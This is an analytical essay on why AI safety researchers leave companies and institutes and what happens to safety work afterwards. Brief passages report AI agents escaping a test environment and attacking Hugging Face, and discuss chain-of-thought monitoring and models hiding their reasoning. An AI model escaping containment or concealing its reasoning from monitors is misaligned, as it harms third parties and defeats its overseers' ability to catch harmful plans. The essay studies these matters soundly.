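The earlier staffing example assumed that 10% of technical safety workers leave the field each year. The closest we have to a measurement is data on people who finished AI safety fellowships. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 people from nine programmes and found that about 80% were working in AI safety. MATS, which 218 of the 647 had attended, had reported a similar share for its own earlier alumni.

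Both figures probably overstate how many people stay in the field. Clay could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to list it. The dataset also includes some people who were still on a fellowship, and 11% of the total had gone on to a second one. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety, used AI tools and quick personal judgement to decide who counted, and called the result directional. Several readers were surprised that the number was so high. Clay separately estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

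MATS got an even higher figure when it surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. In the results by cohort, about 95% of 106 people said they worked at an AI safety organisation. The commentary on the same results gives the share as 50 to 80% or more, so the categories are evidently loosely defined. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. Also, 33 of the 106 came from the two newest cohorts and had barely had time to leave.

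The estimate of how many alumni work in AI safety depends heavily on those who didn't answer the survey. It had 123 respondents, while The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with a MATS director, put the number of alumni at 446, so about 28% responded. If 95% of respondents work in the field but only half of the others do, the share among all alumni is about 62%. For it to be 80%, about three quarters of the non-respondents would have to work in AI safety. That is quite possible, but the survey can't confirm it.

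Even if the 80% figure were accurate, it would understate retention, because some fellows never got a job in the field and so never left one. Suppose the average fellow finished two years ago. If all of them found work in AI safety and 80% remain, about 11% left each year. If 10 of every 100 fellows never found such work, then 80 of the other 90 remain, and about 6% left each year. These rates are close to the 5% and 10% in the staffing example, so those are reasonable guesses for people early in their careers. We can infer little from them about veterans, whose departures do the most harm, because most fellows are too new to the field.

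A snapshot of where people work now also doesn't show who left and came back. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described how Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was leaving the company and reportedly rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. An attrition figure for OpenAI would have counted Weng's first departure without subtracting the return.

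### Government institutes

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a government institute that tests advanced AI models, and neither publishes how many people leave it. The American institute has had the harder time. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the US AI Safety Institute. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), every probationary employee at NIST expected to be fired, and the cuts would gut the institute. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, and the institute was little more than a year old, so firing them could have removed much of its staff.

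Both reports appeared before the dismissals and described what people expected, so they don't establish how many people the institute lost. Later totals are too broad to help. The American Institute of Physics reported that over 15,000 people left federal science agencies, from NASA to the Department of Energy, in 2025. About 5,000 of them accepted an offer of continued pay in return for resigning.

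Leaders' departures are better documented. The administration reorganised the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Chris Fall became its director in April 2026. He resigned in July, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government technology news site MeriTalk called this the second change of leadership in three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. But in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the "tiny" division still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

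Britain's AI Security Institute looks steadier, at least from outside. It says it has more than 100 technical staff. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from 2026, reported roughly 100 employees in total and £360 million in government funding, while CAISI was to receive about $10 million for the year. The institute's leadership has also changed, but less abruptly. Henry de Zoete took over from an interim director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, until then the chief technology officer, would become vice-chair and also advise the government's AI Taskforce.

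A stable headcount is weak evidence of low attrition. An institute that loses 30 people and hires 30 ends the year the same size, but with 30 newcomers to train. If the American cuts went ahead as planned, better pay or shorter hours would not have prevented them, because the employer was ending the jobs.

### The records that would settle it

A researcher would need dated rosters of safety teams to find out whether safety staff leave unusually often. Each roster would list everyone on a team on, say, 1 January 2025, and record where each person was one and two years later: on the same team, in other safety work at the company, in non-safety work there, in safety work elsewhere, or out of the field. The researcher could calculate all three rates from these records. The rosters would also have to include people who joined and left between those dates, or the rates would miss the quickest departures.

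A better comparison would match each safety researcher with someone on another research team at the same company who has similar seniority and joined at about the same time, since new recruits and people with large shareholdings leave at different rates. Matching within one company also controls for events that affect everyone there, such as a boardroom crisis or a rival's hiring spree. The comparison between Kokotajlo's count and SignalFire's rate lacks this matching.

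If safety staff left at 20% a year and their counterparts at 10%, a one-year study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Over two years, 36% and 19% would leave, so about 110 people in each group would be enough. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, so one company might be just large enough for a two-year study. If one departure makes others more likely, the study would need more people, preferably from several companies.

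Companies could do this from their payroll records in an afternoon, but they have been reluctant even to say how many safety staff they have. Outsiders can approximate a roster from the author lists of published papers, as Zeki did for AlphaFold2. Of that paper's 29 authors, 13 have left in the five years since it appeared in 2021. That is about 11% a year, close to the 12% that SignalFire's figure implies for DeepMind as a whole. An author list would work less well for safety teams, because it leaves out people who maintain classifiers or review launches and never publish.

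## Why do they leave, and how common is burnout?

Payroll records could show how often safety staff leave, but not why. Losing people to exhaustion is a different problem from losing them to better offers or disagreements over principle. The explanation that responsible AI workers have discussed most openly is burnout, which is lasting exhaustion, detachment and a sense of ineffectiveness caused by work.

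*Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (Heikkilä, 2022), an MIT Technology Review article, describes the burnout of Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She had been at Google for two years before she realised she needed a break. She was having regular breakdowns, but understood that she was burnt out only after talking to a therapist, and took medical leave. Rumman Chowdhury, who directed Twitter's machine learning ethics team, had a similar experience. IAPP's *Burnout high among responsible AI teams* (2022), a summary of the same article, quotes her as saying she had "burned out really hard at one point". Abhishek Gupta, a consultant who founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, told Heikkilä that burnout was becoming more common in such teams.

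We can't tell from testimonies like these how common burnout is, because a reporter writing about burnout looks for people who have had it. Mitchell and Chowdhury could have appeared in the article whether one in twenty or half of their colleagues had burned out.

### What practitioners told interviewers

Academic interviewers can ask the same questions of people without a dramatic story. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. Most found it hard to show what they had achieved, partly because their companies had no measure for it. Success in this work is also hard to see, because if a reviewer catches nine out of ten serious faults before launch, customers, journalists and senior executives hear only about the tenth.

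A few of the 26 described stress-related problems, and some had left their organisations by October 2020. Neither fact is strong evidence of how common burnout is. If "a few" means three, and the 26 were a random sample, the true share with stress-related problems could be anywhere from about 2% to 30%. SignalFire's retention figures imply that 11 to 20% of staff leave a large AI company each year, so we would expect three to five people out of 26 to leave within a year for all sorts of reasons.

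The interviewees had been with their organisations for more than five years on average, but this may make staff seem more settled than they are, because interviewers find long-serving staff more easily. Interviewers have only a tenth as long to meet someone who burns out after a year as they do to meet someone who stays for ten.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of how the job wears people down. Ali interviewed 25 people, nearly all of them current or former responsible AI workers. They described product teams as mostly friendly, but that wasn't enough to get their recommendations adopted. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set the launch dates. Teams often asked for an ethics review only when a product was nearly finished, so any serious objection threatened the launch.

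Reviewers mostly had no power to order a change, so they relied on persuasion. One, whom the study calls Dave, found out in advance who had the most influence on a product team. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help engineers make a better product. Reorganisations undid much of this effort, and they were so frequent that one intern had three bosses in three months. A reviewer might spend six months winning a product manager's trust and have to start again when the company moved that manager to another team.

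When no procedure forces a company to deal with a problem, someone has to choose to raise it. Ali and colleagues call this the "individualization of risk". Companies promoted people for meeting launch dates and improving product metrics, so a person who slowed a launch could damage their own career. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer, quit that job because of this pressure. He expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without any protection. He said the company didn't acknowledge the stress.

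Many interviewees thought that colleagues from marginalised groups faced more of this risk. Some of those colleagues had experienced discrimination, felt obliged to speak up more often, and met more hostility when they did. If that is right, companies may be losing the people who are quickest to notice certain harms.

Ali contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited nondisclosure agreements or legal advice. This could bias the results in either direction. People with grievances may be more willing to talk, but those with the most serious grievances may also be more likely to have signed such agreements. The study is good evidence that the pressure exists and that it drove at least one person to leave, but we can't tell from it how many others left for the same reason.

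*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In more than 120 of them, practitioners had less organisational support than colleagues who build and launch products. The review identifies understaffing as a major driver of burnout, citing six studies in which practitioners went beyond their formal roles to keep the work going. Companies have since created more dedicated jobs, but responsible AI teams remain small beside product teams. In some studies, practitioners also reported that colleagues avoid responsible AI and choose work with better resources.

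The agreement among so many studies is stronger evidence about causes than about frequency. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can establish that people on understaffed responsible AI teams feel burnt out, but not that they burn out more often than people on other understaffed teams in the same company.

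### People who test models with disturbing material

Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can prevent it. Some spend hours writing requests for racist propaganda or sexual material involving children. To write these requests, they have to imagine being someone who wants such material, whereas content moderators read it.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that playing this role brings its own dangers. It cites an experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character in virtual reality, although they knew the character wasn't real. Red-teamers also know they are talking to a machine, but some report guilt, nightmares and moral injury. Moral injury is the guilt or shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest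 moral beliefs.

Research on red-teamers' mental health was still scarce at the end of 2024, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), one of the few studies with numbers, surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. Most of them moderated content or labelled data, and only nine of those surveyed did any red teaming. Some participants described intrusive thoughts and guilt outside working hours. Zhang and colleagues also found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves.

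The averages are less alarming than the quotations. Respondents rated their sleep at about 3.5 out of 5, between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent longer each day on harmful content without a break slept worse. The correlation was 0.43, so the length of these stretches accounts for about 18% of the variation in sleep quality. Red-teamers' median stretch was 1.5 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the whole group, so their sleep may be less affected.

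The survey covered people still doing the work, and companies helped recruit them, so it probably missed some who had quit because of their symptoms. Experiences also differ between employers. Pendse and colleagues note that red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about the task.

### More common than in other jobs?

None of the studies by Rakova, Ali or Zhang and their colleagues measured burnout against a comparison group. As with exit rates, the fairest comparison would be with other engineers at the same companies, including people who had recently left.

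Suppose 40% of responsible AI staff were burnt out. If 38% of product engineers were too, the cause would probably be something about technology companies in general, and burnout could not explain why responsible AI staff in particular leave. If only 20% of product engineers were burnt out, the cause would more likely be something about responsible AI work.

### Which kinds of strain would rest cure?

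People can recover from a heavy workload if they have some control over it. An engineer with too much to do can postpone one task, drop another and take Friday off. A reviewer whose deadline depends on someone else's launch date can only work longer, which is tiring, or check less and know that the job was done badly. The next launch arrives before the reviewer has recovered. After enough rounds, the reviewer has all three parts of burnout. They are exhausted, they no longer expect effort to make a difference, and they have begun to care less to protect themselves.

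*From Gains to Strains* (2025), a survey of software developers who use generative AI, fits this account. Developers whose job demands were one standard deviation higher scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on burnout, and those with one standard deviation more autonomy and learning resources scored 0.36 lower. Autonomy and learning resources were related to burnout nearly as strongly as job demands were. These are correlations, and burnt-out people may judge the same demands to be heavier. The respondents were not safety staff, but there is no obvious reason why a lack of autonomy would bother safety staff less.

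Rest helps with exhaustion, and a long enough break may cure it if the workload was temporary. Rest also helps people who are strained by the material they look at, because they can stop looking at it. Zhang and colleagues' respondents rated disconnecting from work as their most useful way of coping. But if a team of three has the work of six, someone who takes a month's leave will return to the same workload and a month's backlog.

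Time off helps even less when people have responsibility without authority. Dave expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, but he had neither the seniority to make that decision nor protection from the consequences. Working fewer hours would not have solved that problem. In a survey cited by Ali and colleagues, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. All advisers have some advice ignored, but it becomes a strain when the company also blames them for the outcome.

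Moral distress is being unable to do what one believes is right. It can affect someone who works 35 hours a week and sleeps well. People who lose an argument can still think the decision is reasonable, but a person in moral distress believes that it will harm others and that their own work helps to carry it out. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews with nine practitioners, Malone-Gawu (2025) uses the term "ethical fatigue" for what people feel after repeatedly raising fairness concerns. Rest may ease the distress for a while, but the person returns to the same decision. The distress ends only when the company changes course, the person changes their mind, or they leave.

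If people leave because management ignores them, the company loses the benefit of their findings and then loses the staff too. It could still keep some of them with higher pay or longer holidays, but it would be paying for findings it still ignores.

### What people said when they resigned

The interview studies are mainly about ethics and fairness. Much of the evidence on safety staff at frontier companies comes from what people said publicly when they left. Daniel Kokotajlo's description of colleagues at OpenAI "individually giving up" in 2024 sounds more like a conclusion that staying would change nothing than like exhaustion. But he was describing other people's motives, and "giving up" could cover several.

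Zoë Hitzig gave more specific reasons for resigning from OpenAI in February 2026, after two years as a researcher there. In a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." (Scripps News, *AI safety shake-up*), Hitzig objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and Hitzig feared that earning money from advertising would tempt OpenAI to use this information to manipulate them. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, Hitzig had once believed in helping AI developers get ahead of the problems they would create, but the events of that week confirmed a "slow realization" that OpenAI had stopped asking the questions Hitzig had joined to help answer.

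OpenAI's advertising plan was therefore the last of several things that disappointed Hitzig. If OpenAI had dropped the plan, Hitzig might have stayed, or might have left a few months later anyway. A sabbatical would almost certainly have made no difference.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned the same month with a letter that is much harder to interpret. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprinted it in full. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to act on one's values, in himself, at Anthropic and in society. He thanked his colleagues, listed work he was proud of, and said he had achieved what he wanted there. He planned to write and perhaps take a degree in poetry. He didn't mention burnout or name any decision by Anthropic that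 he opposed.

Global News reported that Sharma was leaving over fears that the world was in peril, while CNN reported that he hadn't given a reason, which is closer to what Sharma wrote. His remark about values suggests some moral distress, but someone who has finished a set of projects and wants a different life could have written most of the rest. Anthropic told CNN that Sharma had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

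Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 because he was concerned that AI could cause human extinction, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (Associated Press, 2026) said his concern was about irresponsible behaviour by Anthropic and its competitors.

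*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon's warning. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Both men were Anthropic employees when they made these statements. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways to deliberately pace AI development. That is about three times the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found at four of those companies.

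Grave worry about AI is thus common among people who stay, and cannot by itself explain why others leave. Two colleagues may agree that the danger is serious but disagree about where they can reduce it. One thinks a safety researcher inside the company can still prevent some mistakes, while the other thinks working there mainly helps the company go faster. They may also differ, for example, in how much they have saved and whether they have another job offer.

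### Protest, or a better place to work?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has the impression that most of the safety staff who left did so because the workplace was unpleasant and they expected their research to go better elsewhere. Kokotajlo's account points instead to disillusionment with the company itself. So does Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in 2024, quoted by Lichtenberg, in which he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

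The two explanations overlap. A workplace can become unpleasant because its leaders keep putting a team's concerns last, and research may go better elsewhere because another employer takes it more seriously. Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities and then joined Anthropic, which fits either explanation. The disagreement matters most for what OpenAI could have done. A better manager might have kept people if the trouble was tense meetings and poor management, but would have had little to offer them if it was the company's priorities. Shlegeris and Kokotajlo both gave impressions, not counts of people's reasons.

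Rival offers, rather than protest, explain some departures. Hawley reported that the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic around the time Sharma resigned, to become head of preparedness at OpenAI. Scandinaro's announcement warned, as a protest letter might, of extreme and even irrecoverable harm from AI. Two other Anthropic researchers, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, said they were leaving to "start something new".

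Job offers probably explain where people go better than they explain why people start looking. An unhappy researcher may accept a smaller raise than a contented one would turn down, and then give the new job as the reason for leaving. Shares that an employee receives over several years are a reason to stay until the last of them arrives, but by then they may be worth enough for the employee to live without a salary. CNN noted in February that OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for stock market listings, which make such shares easier to sell. Money may therefore have helped some people act on a decision they had made for other reasons. Money alone is a poor explanation for Sharma's departure, since he announced no new job.

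The reasons people publish for leaving are also a distorted sample. Suppose 100 safety researchers leave their companies, 40 of them over safety and 60 for better jobs, family or rest. Ten of the 40 publish a statement, and so does one of the 60. Safety is then the subject of 91% of the published statements, although it was the reason for only 40% of the departures. The real proportions are unknown, but people who leave for everyday reasons, such as a shorter commute, seldom explain their departure publicly. People who say nothing may still have been unhappy, since nondisclosure agreements like those in Ali and colleagues' study can keep them from speaking.

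A resignation letter is good evidence of what the writer was willing to say in public, and it sometimes contains facts that others can check. For example, others can check whether OpenAI planned to put advertisements in ChatGPT, whatever Hitzig's motives were. But a letter can't prove that the writer would have stayed if the company had acted differently, and the writer may not know. What people give up by leaving is better evidence of their reasons. Someone who leaves a well-paid job with nothing else arranged was probably unhappy there or badly wanted a different life, while someone who moves to a similar job at a rival may have had a good offer.

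## What happens to a company's safety work after people leave?

When someone who works on safety leaves, the company can give their work to a colleague, hire a successor, move it to another team or let it lapse. The effect on safety depends on that choice and on what the person contributed outside their job description, such as knowing whom to call at an outside organisation.

### Five mechanisms

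Research can stop when the person leading it leaves. Suppose a researcher leaves after spending eight months on a method for detecting when a model deceives its users. The colleagues who inherit it have their own projects, and if none of them believes in the method as much, the work stops. The company can also lose tacit knowledge, the know-how that people haven't written down. An experienced tester may know that a score of zero on a certain hacking task usually means that the software crashed, not that the model failed. A successor who doesn't know this will report that the model is harmless.

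A departure also leaves fewer people to argue for caution when the company makes decisions. If two of the eight people at a launch meeting regularly ask for more testing and one of them leaves, the other has to argue alone. Work with outsiders can break down too, because an external evaluator needs someone inside the company who knows which records exist and can get permission to share them. Finally, the people who stay may keep their worries to themselves if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that the company got rid of a colleague for speaking up.

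Outsiders can check for some of this damage by looking at whether papers keep appearing, whether a safety report accompanies a new model, and how much access evaluators get. But they can't sit in on launch meetings or count the concerns employees decide not to raise, so a company could lose its most persuasive internal critic and look the same from outside for a year.

### Google's Ethical AI team

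Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. In late 2020 Gebru was co-writing a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet. Google's managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set out conditions for staying, and in December Google told her it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her old messages for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru.

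Google put the team into a new responsible AI centre under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering. Samy Bengio, the research manager above both women, resigned two months later. The disputed paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, still came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known in its field.

The damage to Google's links with outside researchers is easier to see. FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in computing, suspended the company's sponsorship that spring, and a few academics turned down research money from Google. But they were protesting how Google had treated the two women. If both had left quietly for university posts, the conference would have had no reason to act.

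Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had begun an extra review of papers on sensitive topics earlier that year and had asked some authors to strike a more positive tone. Google was therefore already restricting what its researchers could publish before Gebru left, and her departure was partly a result of that. Her colleagues' later caution about speaking out could come from the review, the dismissals or both.

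Google has not published how many launches the team changed before and after people left, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its products became less fair.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had both spread safety and responsibility staff across other groups. The companies argued that safety work should happen throughout the company rather than in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is better at getting resources and a say in decisions.

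OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than they are. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. The team published its first results that December, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The researchers had a weak model supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superhuman machine. The strong model often did better than its supervisor.

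OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to use over four years. People often shorten this to 20% of the company's computing power, which is a much bigger promise. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of the original amount is less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

OpenAI seems not to have kept even the smaller promise. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power it was due. Leike wrote on leaving that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI has not published how much the team received, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

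OpenAI's Superalignment team was shrinking before its leaders left. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists one member who resigned in February 2024, another alignment researcher who left in March, and two researchers whom OpenAI reportedly fired in April over alleged leaks. One of those two had already moved from Superalignment to work on reasoning, according to Silicon. A December 2023 OpenAI post about the team's research grants had credited ten people, not counting administrators and press staff. Transformer found that only three of them still worked at OpenAI in mid-May. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left that week, and OpenAI closed the team.

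OpenAI said its other research teams would take over the work, and that this change had begun weeks earlier. If so, the leaders' exits did not cause Superalignment's closure, though they may have made it final. John Schulman, another co-founder, led alignment work until he also left in August 2024. The people who had inherited Superalignment's projects thus lost two sets of leaders in three months, which makes it harder to pass on knowledge that was never written down.

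OpenAI kept publishing safety papers after Leike left in May 2024. In June it published a method in which a model trained to criticise computer code helps people find errors in it, and Leike was a co-author. But a paper that appears a month after someone leaves reports experiments done long before, so it can't show whether anyone began the next project. OpenAI still publishes alignment research in 2026, but it is now a much larger company with different staff, and it would probably be doing so even if every Superalignment project had ended in May 2024.

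The shortage of computing power came before most of the exits and explains any lost research at least as well as they do. In the model where people and resources can't replace each other, a team short of computing power loses little output when a few researchers leave. Sutskever and Leike might also have mattered as the people best placed to demand the computing power OpenAI had promised. But they had ten months to demand it, Sutskever as a co-founder, and by Leike's account they still didn't get enough.

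People also connect the departures with OpenAI's hurried testing of GPT-4o. According to *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a Washington Post article reprinted by the Press Herald, an OpenAI representative said the company had "squeezed" the safety tests into a week. OpenAI's spokesperson denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. GPT-4o came out on 13 May, the day before OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving, so his exit and Leike's can't have caused the rush. More likely, the same pressure to launch shortened the tests and annoyed the people who left.

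The resignations may have done some good. Within days, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that it was fine if meeting the company's safety standard delayed releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). That was easy to write, but OpenAI also took a firmer step by cancelling the clauses that had stopped current and former employees from criticising it. Daniel Kokotajlo had given up shares in the company to keep that freedom. OpenAI dropped the clauses in the month when several leavers were drawing attention to them, though it might have done so eventually anyway.

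### Preparedness and two smaller teams

OpenAI's Preparedness team did work more closely tied to each launch. It tested whether new models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and it designed ways to contain the danger. Its leadership changed so often that it is a good case for checking whether losing a leader quickly damages safety work.

| Period | Who was in charge | What happened next |
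|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He moved to healthcare applications |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | Several teams shared the work | OpenAI advertised for a new head in December |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He moved to work on self-improving AI |
| Since July 2026 | Separate leads for each kind of risk | They report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety |

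None of the three heads lasted a year. Scandinaro held the job for about six months, and *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered up to $555,000 in base pay for it. All three stayed at OpenAI when they left the post, so their successors could at least ask them questions. OpenAI told CNBC that Mądry would still work on core safety problems (NBC Los Angeles, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*).

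An unnamed former senior employee told Obsolete that, in their opinion, Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety job with any real power. Of the five staff who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee under Altman in May 2024, only two were in the same or similar jobs by April 2025. Another former employee complained that they could never tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. A company where this is so hard to find out loses a lot of knowledge each time someone leaves.

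OpenAI's safety practice slipped in places around the time Candela moved. In April 2025 the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, arguing that the model wasn't advanced enough to need one. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, a description the company called unfair. A new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangers to test for, dropped an earlier promise to test models after extra training in risky subjects. But Candela had helped write that version and had been gone for only three weeks. OpenAI had also limited GPT-4o's tests to a week while Mądry was still head of Preparedness, so having someone in that job did not prevent short tests.

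OpenAI disbanded two smaller teams in the same period. AGI Readiness advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, partly because of limits on what he could publish, and OpenAI moved his team members to other departments. In early 2026, OpenAI closed the other team, Mission Alignment, and described this as routine reorganisation. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August.

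These teams advised and explained more than they tested, so there are no scores or reports to compare from before and after people left. The likely loss is influence over decisions. Brundage publicly argued that no company was ready for such systems and that the United States should cooperate with China on safety, which put him at odds with Altman. His staff kept their jobs by moving to other departments, but that did not give anyone else his seniority or willingness to disagree.

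In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left during another reorganisation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, who wrote that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who also ran research, so that the teams could influence models earlier. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that hundreds of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

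Then, in August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, which the company denied. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* without asking OpenAI for comment, and added the denial a day later. The newspaper and OpenAI agree on most of the facts. Senior staff in existing teams took over cyber, biological and other risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether that arrangement is still a team. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian summary of the report, adds that Scandinaro now studies AI that improves itself, one of the dangers Preparedness was meant to foresee.

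Splitting the work among specialists helps because a tester who sits with the engineers building a model's hacking skills will hear about a new skill sooner. The danger is that nobody checks what the skills make possible together. Each specialist might pass a model that is only fairly good at hacking and fairly good at improving its own code, even though it could combine those skills to break into other computers and use them to improve itself.

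OpenAI has so far continued to apply its Preparedness Framework after the reorganisation. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it classified its Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given before. The rating means that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also obliges OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, so a company that had stopped taking the policy seriously would have had good reason to choose a lower rating. However, some of the tests probably began before the reorganisation, and a single rating can't show whether OpenAI will catch less obvious dangers under the new arrangement.

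People outside safety were also leaving OpenAI. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists the company's chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and several other commercial leaders among the recent departures. Some safety staff may therefore have left because of general turmoil before a stock market listing rather than a disagreement about safety.

### The dismissals of October 2026

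On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) described them as two safety researchers and a programme manager. Other outlets describe all three as researchers.

Much of their work concerned a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes to itself while solving a problem. People or other models can read these notes and sometimes catch a harmful plan before the model acts on it. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to preserve this ability. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Companies could lose this ability if they make models more capable by letting them do more of their thinking without writing it down.

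*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, describes what the researchers did in their last months at the company. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had drafted a proposal that all companies rule out designs that hide a model's reasoning, and he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research. He had complained inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. Wang had coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up, and had signed the July open letter calling for it.

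Then, on 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigators looking for the source of the leak asked the three to unlock their phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher working on the METR investigation, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

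By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation. Korbak said it objected to how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said it told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said it accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had access from an earlier task and had asked the company to remove it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem.

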